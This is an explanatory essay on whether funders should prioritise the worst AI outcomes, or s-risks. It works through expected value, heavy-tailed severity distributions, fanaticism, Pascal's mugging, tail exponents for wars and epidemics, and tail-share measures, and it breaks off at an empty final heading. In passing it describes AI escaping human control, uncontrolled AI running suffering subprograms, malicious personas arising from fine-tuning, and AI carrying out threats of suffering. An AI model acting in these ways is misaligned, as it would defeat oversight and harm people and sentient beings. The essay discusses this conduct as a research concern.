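# Heavy-tailed harm, tiny probabilities and the case for focusing on the worst AI outcomes

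## The decision and what is needed to make it

An AI failure is an outcome in which advanced AI escapes human control or people put it to disastrous use. The harm from such failures could vary enormously. Some would resemble past industrial or financial disasters, some could end humanity, and researchers have described a few that would fill much of the future with suffering. A foundation, government or individual donor with money to spend on reducing the harm has to decide which failures to work against, and how.

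The money can fund three kinds of work. Prevention makes AI failure of every kind less likely, and includes most research on keeping AI systems under human control. Ordinary softening makes the more probable kinds of failure somewhat less bad, for instance by preparing hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks. Worst-case work tries to keep an AI failure out of the worst tail, the small set of possible outcomes with the highest severity, where severity means how bad an outcome is if it happens. If a funder weighs each outcome's harm by its probability, worst-case work can be the best use of the money even when the outcomes it targets are very improbable. Some people take that as a discovery about where the money should go, while others take it as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

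### S-risks and fail-safe measures

Much of the argument for worst-case work concerns s-risks, or suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They mean "astronomical" fairly literally, citing published estimates that allow for 10²⁵ minds around a single star and for the eventual settlement of tens of millions of galaxies. Misery among even a small fraction of those minds would exceed all the suffering in history. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* gives a permanent global dictatorship and the mass exploitation of artificial sentient beings as possible routes to an s-risk, but counts a dystopia as an s-risk only if the suffering becomes astronomical, for example by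 spreading to other planets.

The definition covers outcomes that people would rank differently against human extinction. Sotala and Gloor describe one kind in which a fraction of a huge population suffers horribly while most live well. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might still prefer that future to an empty universe. In another kind, unhappy lives predominate among all the people who will ever live, and the same utilitarian would prefer the empty universe. Sotala and Gloor also argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in probability, so not everyone who works on s-risks accepts that the probabilities are tiny.

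The proposal to aim AI safety work at such outcomes goes back to *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a report for the research group that is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gloor begins with how much has to go right for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to produce a very good future. The right people have to build it, and they must have a satisfactory account of which values it should have, know how to give it those values, and avoid a range of further technical mistakes. Some failures would be far worse than others, and avoiding the worst may be much easier than achieving one excellent future. Gloor therefore wanted some people to work on "fail-safe" measures, which would reduce the suffering that results if control over the AI fails.

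Gloor sorts the bad outcomes by how much control the builders had. In "controlled AI gone bad", the builders get the AI they wanted, but their goals are terrible. Religious fundamentalists, for example, might build an AI to punish sinners. In a "near miss", the builders mean well and almost succeed. They might give the AI a goal that specifies human-like beings and the conditions in which such beings flourish, but a programming mistake makes the specified conditions miserable, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with beings living in them. An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended and that probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. Any suffering would then be a by-product, for example if the AI ran vast numbers of worker programs that can suffer.

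The remedy for the first class is better values among the builders, which Gloor does not count as fail-safe. For near misses, the fail-safe approach is to first solve the safety problems that would be worst if only half solved. For uncontrolled AI, it is to concentrate research on the AI designs whose failures would involve the most suffering. Gloor tentatively suggests which designs those are. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would use nearly all its resources for that. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip would have almost all its resources free for simulations and other computations in which suffering could arise, so its failure might be worse. This is armchair reasoning about systems that did not exist, and a funder should treat it as a hypothesis.

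Gloor also proposes "graceful fails", such as a simpler and less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. Gloor concedes that it is difficult to choose the check and make sure it triggers in the right circumstances. Developers who take no safety precautions would also have little reason to install one.

Worst-case work has since moved closer to ordinary research on language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for two main lines of work in 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The first studies malicious personas, which can emerge when developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad behaviour and it becomes malicious in general. The second studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off and might keep a conflict between AI systems from becoming catastrophic. The Center's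 *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the first line is narrowing to malevolent personas specifically and that a shortage of staff is holding back the second. Funders already face this choice, since the Center lists Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its institutional donors. Such a grant may not help, and part of the Center's own research asks whether its interventions could backfire and make s-risks worse.

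### Expected value, utility and heavy tails

Comparing such grants requires a common measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper mainly about the loss of human control over AI, says that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, although a very severe but unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one. Expected value makes this comparison exact. It is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When every outcome is neutral or bad, it is simpler to count harm, and the sum is the expected harm. A 10% chance of 1 unit of harm and a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 units both have an expected harm of 0.1.

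Expected utility differs from expected value. A utility function sets how much each outcome counts in a decision, and it need not be proportional to the outcome's value. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) explains that it may be any increasing function of value, including one with a ceiling. If a funder counts the square root of harm, an outcome a million times as bad as another counts only a thousand times as much, rather than the million times it would count under expected value.

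A severity distribution gives the probability of each level of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such distributions from a panel of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For each of 24 AI risks, the panel divided its probability among five levels of harm in the next five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and with no new safeguards, it put 21.5% on the top level. That level starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no subdivisions, so it includes both an event that kills a million people and one that kills everyone. The study is informative about ordinary failures but gives almost no information about the worst tail.

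Yet the shape of the tail can matter more than anything below it. Human heights cluster around an average: Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, note that most American men are within 10 inches of 5 feet 9. Wealth behaves differently, since the richest people have many orders of magnitude more than the typical person. Wealth is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, in which each further step of the same size cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. Formally, a quantity X has a heavy tail if, for every μ > 0,

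lim sup (as x → ∞) of Pr(X > x) / e^(−μx) = ∞.

In words, however slowly an exponential curve falls, the ratio of the tail probability to that curve reaches arbitrarily high values further out. For example, under an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of one above 100 is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Under a Pareto distribution, the best-known heavy-tailed kind, with Pr(X > x) = 1/x², these chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

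Strictly, only a quantity without an upper limit can meet this definition, and the harm from AI may well have a limit. Even if it does, the funder faces the same problem whenever a few rare outcomes account for most of the expected harm. This can happen with only three possible outcomes.

### The standard example

The standard example is an invented case in which three grants compete for the same money. Its numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of AI risk.

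| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.0999 |
| Worst-case failure | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The chance of some AI failure is 10%, and one failure in a thousand is a worst-case failure. Worst-case failures have a probability of 1 in 10,000, but they account for 100 of the total expected harm of 100.0999, or 99.9%. This percentage is the tail share, the fraction of all expected harm that comes from a specified worst fraction of outcomes.

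The three grants cost the same and do the following:

| Grant | Effect | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Cuts the probability of both kinds of failure by 1% | 0.01 × 100.0999 ≈ 1.0 |
| Ordinary softening | Cuts the harm of ordinary failures by 2% | 0.02 × 0.0999 ≈ 0.002 |
| Worst-case work | Turns 5% of worst-case failures into ordinary ones | 0.05 × 0.0001 × 999,999 ≈ 5.0 |

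By expected value, worst-case work is five times as good as prevention and about 2,500 times as good as ordinary softening. This ranking would hold even if the figure of a million were much lower. With all the other numbers fixed, worst-case work is better than ordinary softening once a worst-case failure is more than about 400 times as bad as an ordinary one.

In the example, prevention gets nearly all its value from the same tail as worst-case work. Of the 1.001 units of harm that prevention averts, 1.000 comes from worst-case failures. Without those failures, it averts about 0.001, half as much as ordinary softening. So on these numbers, a funder who decides to ignore the worst tail should pay for ordinary softening rather than prevention.

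The result for prevention also depends on the assumption that prevention cuts both kinds of failure by the same 1%, which near misses put in doubt. Gloor worries that additional progress in AI safety could turn what would have been an uncontrolled AI into a nearly controlled one, causing more suffering. In the standard example, even a one-in-a-billion increase in the probability of a worst-case failure would cancel the whole benefit of making ordinary failures 1% rarer.

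The grants also differ in how likely they are to achieve anything. Ordinary softening does some good whenever an ordinary failure happens, which is about one time in ten. Prevention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a failure. Worst-case work lowers the probability of a worst-case failure from 100 in a million to 95 in a million, so it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of making the difference, and a funder who picks it on expected value will almost certainly change nothing.

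### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The same arithmetic applies to probabilities below 1 in 10,000. If the worst-case failure were a tenth as likely and ten times as harmful, worst-case work would still avert 5 units of harm in expectation. After twenty such changes, the probability would be 1 in 10²⁴ and the work would still avert 5 units. Fanaticism is the thesis that this trade-off has no limit, so any probability, however small, must outweigh any fixed loss if the stakes are high enough.

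Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives a precise version for bad outcomes. Take any two outcomes, a better one, o⁺, and a worse one, o⁻, and any probability p greater than zero. Then there is some third outcome, o*⁻, so bad that rationality requires a preference for o⁻ with certainty over any gamble that yields o*⁻ with a probability of at least p and o⁺ otherwise. In symbols, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

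⟨o⁻⟩ ≻ ⟨o*⁻, p′, o⁺⟩ for all p′ ≥ p.

Fanaticism implies that some catastrophe is so bad that one should accept an ordinary AI failure for certain rather than take a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of that catastrophe, even if the future would otherwise contain no AI failure. Maximizing expected value has the same implication if harm has no upper limit. A certain harm of 1 is preferable to a probability p of harm H whenever pH is greater than 1, and however small p is, some H is larger than 1/p. A bounded utility function has both a minimum and a maximum, and the minimum is enough to block that last step because it limits how large H can be.

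Anti-fanaticism is the opposite requirement, that small enough probabilities get only limited weight, whatever the stakes. Rationality might demand neither, and *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) defends an intermediate position of this kind. So a funder can reject fanaticism and still pay for worst-case work in the standard example, where the probability and the harm are both fixed numbers. The example also differs from a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, because each grant only slightly changes the probability or the amount of harm in a future that stays uncertain. Tarsney points out that most real choices of this sort have that form.

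The best-known case against letting tiny probabilities decide is *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) more than seven trillion layers tall. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But a few symbols are enough to write down such a number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, and multiplying the stakes by the probability seems to favor paying. Yudkowsky posed this as a problem for AI. People would dismiss the threat, but an AI that strictly followed the calculation might let the tiny probability override everything else.

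*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with a promise instead of a threat and with smaller numbers. The victim is the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected utility, measured in happy days of life. His wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, claims magic powers and gets Pascal to admit a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and will keep his word. He then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal hands it over, because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one. All the quantities are finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the old argument that a chance of eternal bliss outweighs any finite loss.

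Some replies to the mugger question the probability rather than the rule, but a funder more immediately needs to know how closely worst-case work resembles paying him. According to *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people sometimes misapply the label to any high-stakes case, whatever its probability. The standard example has a probability of 1 in 10,000, far higher than the mugging's 1 in 10 quadrillion. Actual s-risk scenarios may or may not be far more likely than the mugger's promise, and the Center for Reducing Suffering itself treats it as an open question whether some of the more speculative ones come close to a mugging.

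### The steps of a careful decision

Sotala and Gloor set three conditions for a risk to merit work: the outcome must be severe enough, its probability must be reasonable, and there must be some way to reduce one or the other. The standard example assumes a number for each. The funder has to begin with severity, because the figure of 1,000,000 is a judgement about how much worse one failure would be than another, and that judgement depends partly on ethics. Given a range of severities, the funder can measure how much of the expected harm lies in the worst cases and check whether modest changes to the estimates would change the answer.

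The next step is to check where the probability of 0.0001 comes from. A probability based on a mechanism and some evidence deserves different treatment from one that somebody wrote down because zero seemed overconfident. The choice of a decision rule matters only after that. Expected value is one rule; others cap the weight of extreme outcomes, ignore very small probabilities or penalise grants that will probably achieve nothing. A funder who is unsure how much good and bad the world contains regardless of the grants may find that some of these rules lead to different grants than they first seemed to. The last step is to divide the money, which requires honest estimates of what each grant would achieve (the 1%, 2% and 5% in the example) and of how quickly those effects shrink as more money arrives.

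## Estimating how bad AI failures could be

The standard example assumes that a worst-case failure is a million times as bad as an ordinary one. People usually get figures like this by multiplying guesses about how many minds would suffer, for how long and how intensely. Suppose an ordinary failure makes 10 million people miserable for a year, which is 10 million person-years of misery. A failure that made 10 billion minds just as miserable for a thousand years would cause 10¹³ person-years, a million times as much.

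Changing one guess can change the result enormously. Sotala and Gloor allow for 10²⁵ minds around a single star. If one in a million of them suffered for a year, that would be 10¹⁹ person-years of misery, and the failure would be 10¹² times as bad as the ordinary one. Nobody has the data a funder would need to choose the number of minds.

The result also depends on ethics, so two funders can agree on every fact about an outcome and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Suppose a future has 10²⁰ minds, 99% of them happy and 1% miserable. By Sotala and Gloor's simplest count, with +1 for a happy life and −1 for a miserable one, the total is 0.98 × 10²⁰, which is very good. They also describe the view that no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering. If the miserable 1% suffer that badly, someone with this view would say that the happy lives can't make up for the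 10¹⁸ miserable ones.

### How heavy tails arise

Multiplying uncertain guesses also affects the shape of the distribution. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(severity) = ln(number of minds) + ln(duration) + ln(intensity).

If the three factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. Suppose each logarithm has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error in each factor is a multiple of e, or about 2.7. The standard deviation of the whole, σ, is then

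σ = √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.7.

Severity now has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. A typical error has grown from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 5.7, and one failure in a thousand is at least 210 times as bad as the median failure. The product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal even if the individual factors have other distributions, although the approximation is least accurate far out in the tail.

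The standard example is much more extreme than this, with one failure in a thousand being a million times as bad as the usual kind. A lognormal distribution can only match that with a σ of about 4.5, which would take twenty independent factors like the ones above, or three that are each uncertain by a factor of 13. It would take fewer if the factors tended to rise together, which seems plausible, since an AI that controls more resources could both run more minds and keep them running for longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of logarithms, three factors like the ones above give a σ of about 2.4, and one failure in a thousand is at least 1,900 times as bad as the median.

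A fixed list of factors produces a lognormal distribution, whereas growth that continues until something stops it can produce a power law. In a power law, Pr(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α). The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Suppose the harm from a self-spreading cyberattack starts at 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, while defenders have a constant chance h per unit of time of stopping it. The probability that the attack lasts longer than t is e^(−ht), which is not heavy-tailed at all. But the harm exceeds x only if the attack lasts longer than ln(x)/g, so

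Pr(X > x) = e^(−h·ln(x)/g) = x^(−h/g).

The tail exponent α is the stopping rate h divided by the growth rate g. If the growth rate is twice the stopping rate, α is 0.5, and the chances that the harm passes 10, 100 and 1,000 times its starting level are 32%, 10% and 3%. Under the three-factor lognormal distribution, the chances of passing the same multiples of the median are 9%, 0.4% and 0.003%. In the growth model, faster defenders would shorten the typical attack and make the tail thinner.

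Wars seem to grow in a broadly similar way. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) divides each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving states abroad between 1946 and 2008. The ratio was often 1, partly because the data spread some wars' deaths evenly over several years. Otherwise, tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as common as decreases of the same size. The researchers multiplied such ratios together in a simulation and reproduced the sizes of civil wars and, after raising the intensity of the fighting, those of interstate wars over the past 200 years. Versions without escalation produced too few large wars.

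They also found that civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while interstate wars could go on escalating. Similarly, a growing AI failure might bring a stronger response, as when everyone rushes to patch a computer virus, or it might weaken the people who could respond. The first kind of failure might have a natural limit well below the worst outcomes.

### Deaths in wars, disasters and epidemics

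War deaths offer the best comparison data. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fitted a power law to the 51 largest of 95 wars between states, using maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. The tail exponent was 0.53. (Clauset gives 1.53, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) At 0.53, wars above any given size are about 30% as common as wars above a tenth of that size.

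*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used a longer and rougher record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, including some mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, and got a tail exponent of 0.67. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average if there is no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted the curve there and converted the result back. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people at today's population, this gave an average of about 37 million deaths, compared with about 18 million in the historical record.

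Natural disasters have similar tails. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports tail exponents between about 0.5 and 0.8 for earthquakes, storms, wildfires and miscellaneous accidents since 1900. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method from their war study to 72 epidemics since 429 BC.

| Events | Study | Number in the record | Deaths above which the curve applies | Tail exponent |
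|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 95 | 7,061 (in battle) | 0.53 |
| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 565 | 25,000 | 0.67 |
| Earthquakes, 1900–2013 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 912 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Storms, 1900–2013 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 2,653 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Cirillo and Taleb | 72 | about 200,000 | 0.62 |

The figure for epidemics is shaky, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Only 25 of the 72 outbreaks lie above the threshold, and given the standard error, the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. The distribution may not even be a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution with a σ of 3.58 fits all 72 outbreaks well. A true power law has the same exponent whatever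 threshold the analyst chooses. In the epidemic data, the fitted exponent rises with the threshold, as it did when Corral fitted a power law to simulated lognormal data.

The two fits differ little for outbreaks of the sizes on record, but a lot for larger ones. An epidemic that has killed 33,000 people has about a 1 in 35 chance of going on to kill a billion under Corral's power-law fit, and about a 1 in 240 chance under the lognormal fit. No epidemic has ever killed that many people, so we can't use the historical record to choose between the two curves. Anyone estimating the worst AI failures would have the same difficulty, with far less data.

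Wars help show how large a ratio of a million is. Clauset and colleagues give 7,900 battle deaths for the median interstate war and 16.6 million for the Second World War, about 2,100 times as many. A war that killed all eight billion people alive would be about a million times as deadly as the median one, which is the ratio in the standard example. S-risks could be worse still, because the number of future minds may be far larger than today's population, but none of the disaster data cover harm on that scale.

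### Missing events and short records

Small events are the most likely to go unrecorded. *Power Law for Estimating Underdetection of Foodborne Disease Outbreaks, United States* compares outbreaks reported from 1998 to 2019 with a fitted power law, and estimates that the reports missed about 718 small outbreaks a year but only one large outbreak every three years. An analyst who fits a curve to a record like this without allowing for the missing events will overestimate the share of large events and how heavy the tail is. Fitting only the events above a high threshold avoids the problem but leaves fewer events to work with, as in the epidemic study.

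Records also become more complete over time, which can make a trend appear to worsen. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events*, a study of 2,500 years of Chinese history, draws on 5,338 records of epidemics, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. Better documentation may explain part of the later rise.

Cirillo and Taleb tested how much such flaws matter. In their war study they created 100,000 altered versions of the data by randomly deleting up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and the tail exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. It rose above 1 only when the deletions fell mostly on the largest conflicts, such as the two world wars. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a related test of the war data, in which the exponent was estimated 100,000 times, each time with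 death tolls drawn at random from between historians' low and high figures. These checks suggest that the result holds up despite careless record-keeping, but they can't make up for a record too short to contain the largest events.

The decades since the Second World War are too short a record to show clearly whether large wars have become less likely. Clauset counts ten wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths that began between 1914 and 1939, and only five that began between 1940 and 2003. This decline could be due to chance, because in simulations where the causes of war never change, most histories contain a peace at least as long and as quiet. The present pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before it became clear evidence of a real change. An observer who sees ten or twenty years without a huge AI disaster would similarly learn little about the tail.

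Death tolls from past disasters can be used as recorded or scaled to today's population. The Plague of Justinian killed perhaps 62.5 million people in the sixth century, and the same share of today's population would be more than 2 billion. Cirillo and Taleb get nearly the same exponent for wars whether or not they adjust for population. Clauset objects to the adjustment because it assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen worse. A funder who scales up past disasters to fit a future with trillions of minds extends that assumption much further.

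### Surveys, forecasts and incidents

The best evidence on how severe AI harms could be is expert opinion, but it doesn't come close to covering the most extreme outcomes. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm, the study's top level, within five years. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the chance was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

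These numbers are startlingly high, but a funder should not read them as frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that they summarise experts' beliefs, and that small changes to the wording of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line. The levels also equate very different harms. A loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, which implicitly values a life at $100,000. The researchers concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, rather than one million. The suffering of AI systems, which is central to many s-risk scenarios, did not fit any of the ten areas of harm. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, but the experts found that difficult, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main chart.

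In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events over short periods. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The two medians differed by a factor of about eight, even though extinction is easy to define. Outcomes worse than extinction are harder to define, and a forecast of extinction doesn't measure how likely they are.

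Sotala and Gloor's description of s-risks as "comparable" in probability to extinction is their own judgement, not a survey result. If "comparable" meant equal, the tournament's medians would imply an s-risk probability of 0.38% to 3%, which is 38 to 300 times the probability of a worst-case failure in the standard example. This estimate is rough because "comparable" is imprecise.

Records of actual AI incidents are even less useful for estimating the tail. They can document the privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud that, as Saeri and colleagues note, already harm people every day. But no AI failure has killed a million people, so anyone who fitted a power law to past incidents would have to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude from a few years of data. Small incidents probably go unreported, as small outbreaks of food poisoning do. AI systems also change every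 year, while Clauset's calculations about war depend on the underlying process staying the same.

Forecasts of AI progress have a poor track record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) assessed the forecasts of the previous 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

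Forecasters have sometimes done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed some of these forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Forecasters can greatly underestimate what AI systems will be able to do and still be right about the consequences, including how severe failures would be. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. If progress is faster than expected, failures may come sooner and involve more capable systems, which gives a funder less time. Whether such a failure would kill a thousand people or a billion depends on other factors, such as how quickly it spreads and who can stop it.

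Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* provides a more direct test, using the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks. Their errors were not all in the same direction, since they expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred. So Todd's results justify wider error bars on any forecast about AI, but not multiplying a severity estimate by ten.

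### How widely future suffering could vary

Nobody can measure the worst tail, so estimates depend heavily on arguments about its shape. The s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann considers these arguments in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, starting with ordinary harms such as wars and natural disasters. These suggest that the worst cases deserve special attention, but people usually limit how extreme a case they consider, and hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that kills half the world's population. Baumann then asks whether future suffering is likely to be more skewed than these ordinary harms.

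How much estimates of future suffering vary depends partly on what is being compared. Total suffering might differ enormously between possible futures just because nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and Baumann thinks this uncertainty is of little use for decisions. Baumann therefore compares the average suffering expected in different "world states", such as a civilisation whose most powerful groups cooperate and one where they do not. A world full of hostile AI systems, for example, might produce astronomical suffering or very little, and Baumann uses the average over both possibilities. These averages vary less than the final totals.

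Baumann's main reason for expecting a heavier tail is that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst ones could be many orders of magnitude worse. But war deaths also span many orders of magnitude, and Baumann doubts that expected suffering across world states clearly spans more than about six. This doubt seems reasonable, because knowing how much suffering is physically possible doesn't tell us how likely the worst outcomes are. However, the figure of six is Baumann's own rough guess and isn't based on data.

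Researchers have also described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as an AI that threatens to create suffering to get what it wants and then carries out the threat. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale, and notes that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. The greater uncertainty about the far future leaves room for extreme possibilities, but it also makes the expected suffering in different world states more alike, because nobody can be confident which states would lead to the worst results.

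Baumann has another reason for caution, which is that present-day suffering may not be very concentrated. Some people regard factory farming as by far the largest source, but industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to wild animals may also cause enormous suffering. This evidence is indirect because it concerns how suffering is divided among sources in one world, not how it varies between possible worlds, but Baumann expects the two to be related.

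Baumann considers a lognormal distribution plausible for future suffering, because suffering would be the product of many factors, but leaves the size of σ open. For a rough calculation, suppose the six orders of magnitude are the distance between the mildest world state in a thousand and the worst. Then σ is about 2.2, and the worst state in a thousand is about 1,000 times as bad as the median, since half of the six orders of magnitude lie below the median. With 1,000 in place of 1,000,000 in the standard example, worst-case work averts about 0.005 units of expected harm, and prevention and ordinary softening avert about 0.002 each. Worst-case work still comes first, but it averts only about 2.5 times as much expected harm as ordinary softening, down from about 2,500 times, and a modest error in the assumed effect of any of the grants could reverse the order.

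## Measuring how much expected harm lies in the worst cases

Worst-case failures account for 99.9% of the expected harm in the standard example, but that example has only two kinds of failure. Real failures could be of any severity, so a funder needs a way to measure how much of the expected harm comes from the worst ones. Beyond any single grant, the answer also affects the case for prioritizing s-risks, which Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, bases partly on the premise that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce suffering in the long term.

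In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann states this idea in a testable form, the "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis". It concerns the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst possible futures, counted from the worst down until their probabilities add up to 1%, 5% or 10%. Baumann suggests two thresholds but admits that both are arbitrary. The hypothesis could mean that the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering, or that the worst 5% account for more than 80%.

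An alternative is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If S(q) is the share of expected harm that comes from the worst fraction q of outcomes, then

G = 2 ∫₀¹ S(q) dq − 1.

The Gini coefficient (G) is 0 if all outcomes are equally bad and close to 1 if a few of them contain nearly all the harm. Baumann proposes 0.75 as a threshold. For comparison, the Gini coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

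The Gini coefficient is misleading when the most likely outcome is no harm. Without its worst-case failures, the standard example would have roughly a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of 1 unit. That distribution has no heavy tail, yet its Gini coefficient is 0.9. It is better to measure how concentrated the harm is among only the futures with a failure.

### Tail shares for common distributions

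For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the severity that a failure exceeds with probability u is u^(−1/α) times the minimum. Adding up these severities from u = 0 to u = q, and dividing by the sum from 0 to 1, gives

tail share = q^(1 − 1/α), for α > 1.

For a lognormal distribution, the formula is

tail share = Φ(σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability q. For the worst 1%, z is 2.33. The σ appears because weighting each outcome by its severity moves the bell curve of the logarithm up by σ standard deviations.

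The Gini coefficients are 1/(2α − 1) for the Pareto distribution and erf(σ/2) for the lognormal, where erf is the error function.

| Distribution of severity | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |
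| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 66% | 73% | 0.76 |

An α of 1.16 corresponds to the familiar 80/20 rule, since the worst 20% of outcomes then account for 80% of the harm.

Some of these distributions meet only some of Baumann's thresholds. A lognormal with a σ of 2 meets the threshold for the Gini coefficient but not for either tail share, and the Pareto distribution meets the threshold for the worst 1% but not for the worst 5%. Saying that extreme outcomes dominate therefore means little without specifying the measure used.

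The tail share is more useful to a funder because it can be used directly to compare grants. In the standard example, worst-case work removes 5% of the harm from the worst failure in a thousand. Suppose ordinary softening removes 2% of the harm from all the others. Then worst-case work is better only if the worst failure in a thousand accounts for more than 2/7 (about 29%) of expected harm. That failure's share is 39% for the Pareto distribution in the table and 46% for the lognormal with a σ of 3, but only 14% for the lognormal with a σ of 2.

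With a σ of 2.2, which matches Baumann's rough guess of six orders of magnitude, the worst one in a thousand failures account for about 19% of expected harm, and ordinary softening ranks ahead of worst-case work. In the standard example, worst-case work ranked first when 1,000 replaced 1,000,000. The results differ because a lognormal distribution puts a lot of harm in failures that are much worse than the median but not among the worst one in a thousand, and the example has no such failures.

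### How little evidence separates these cases

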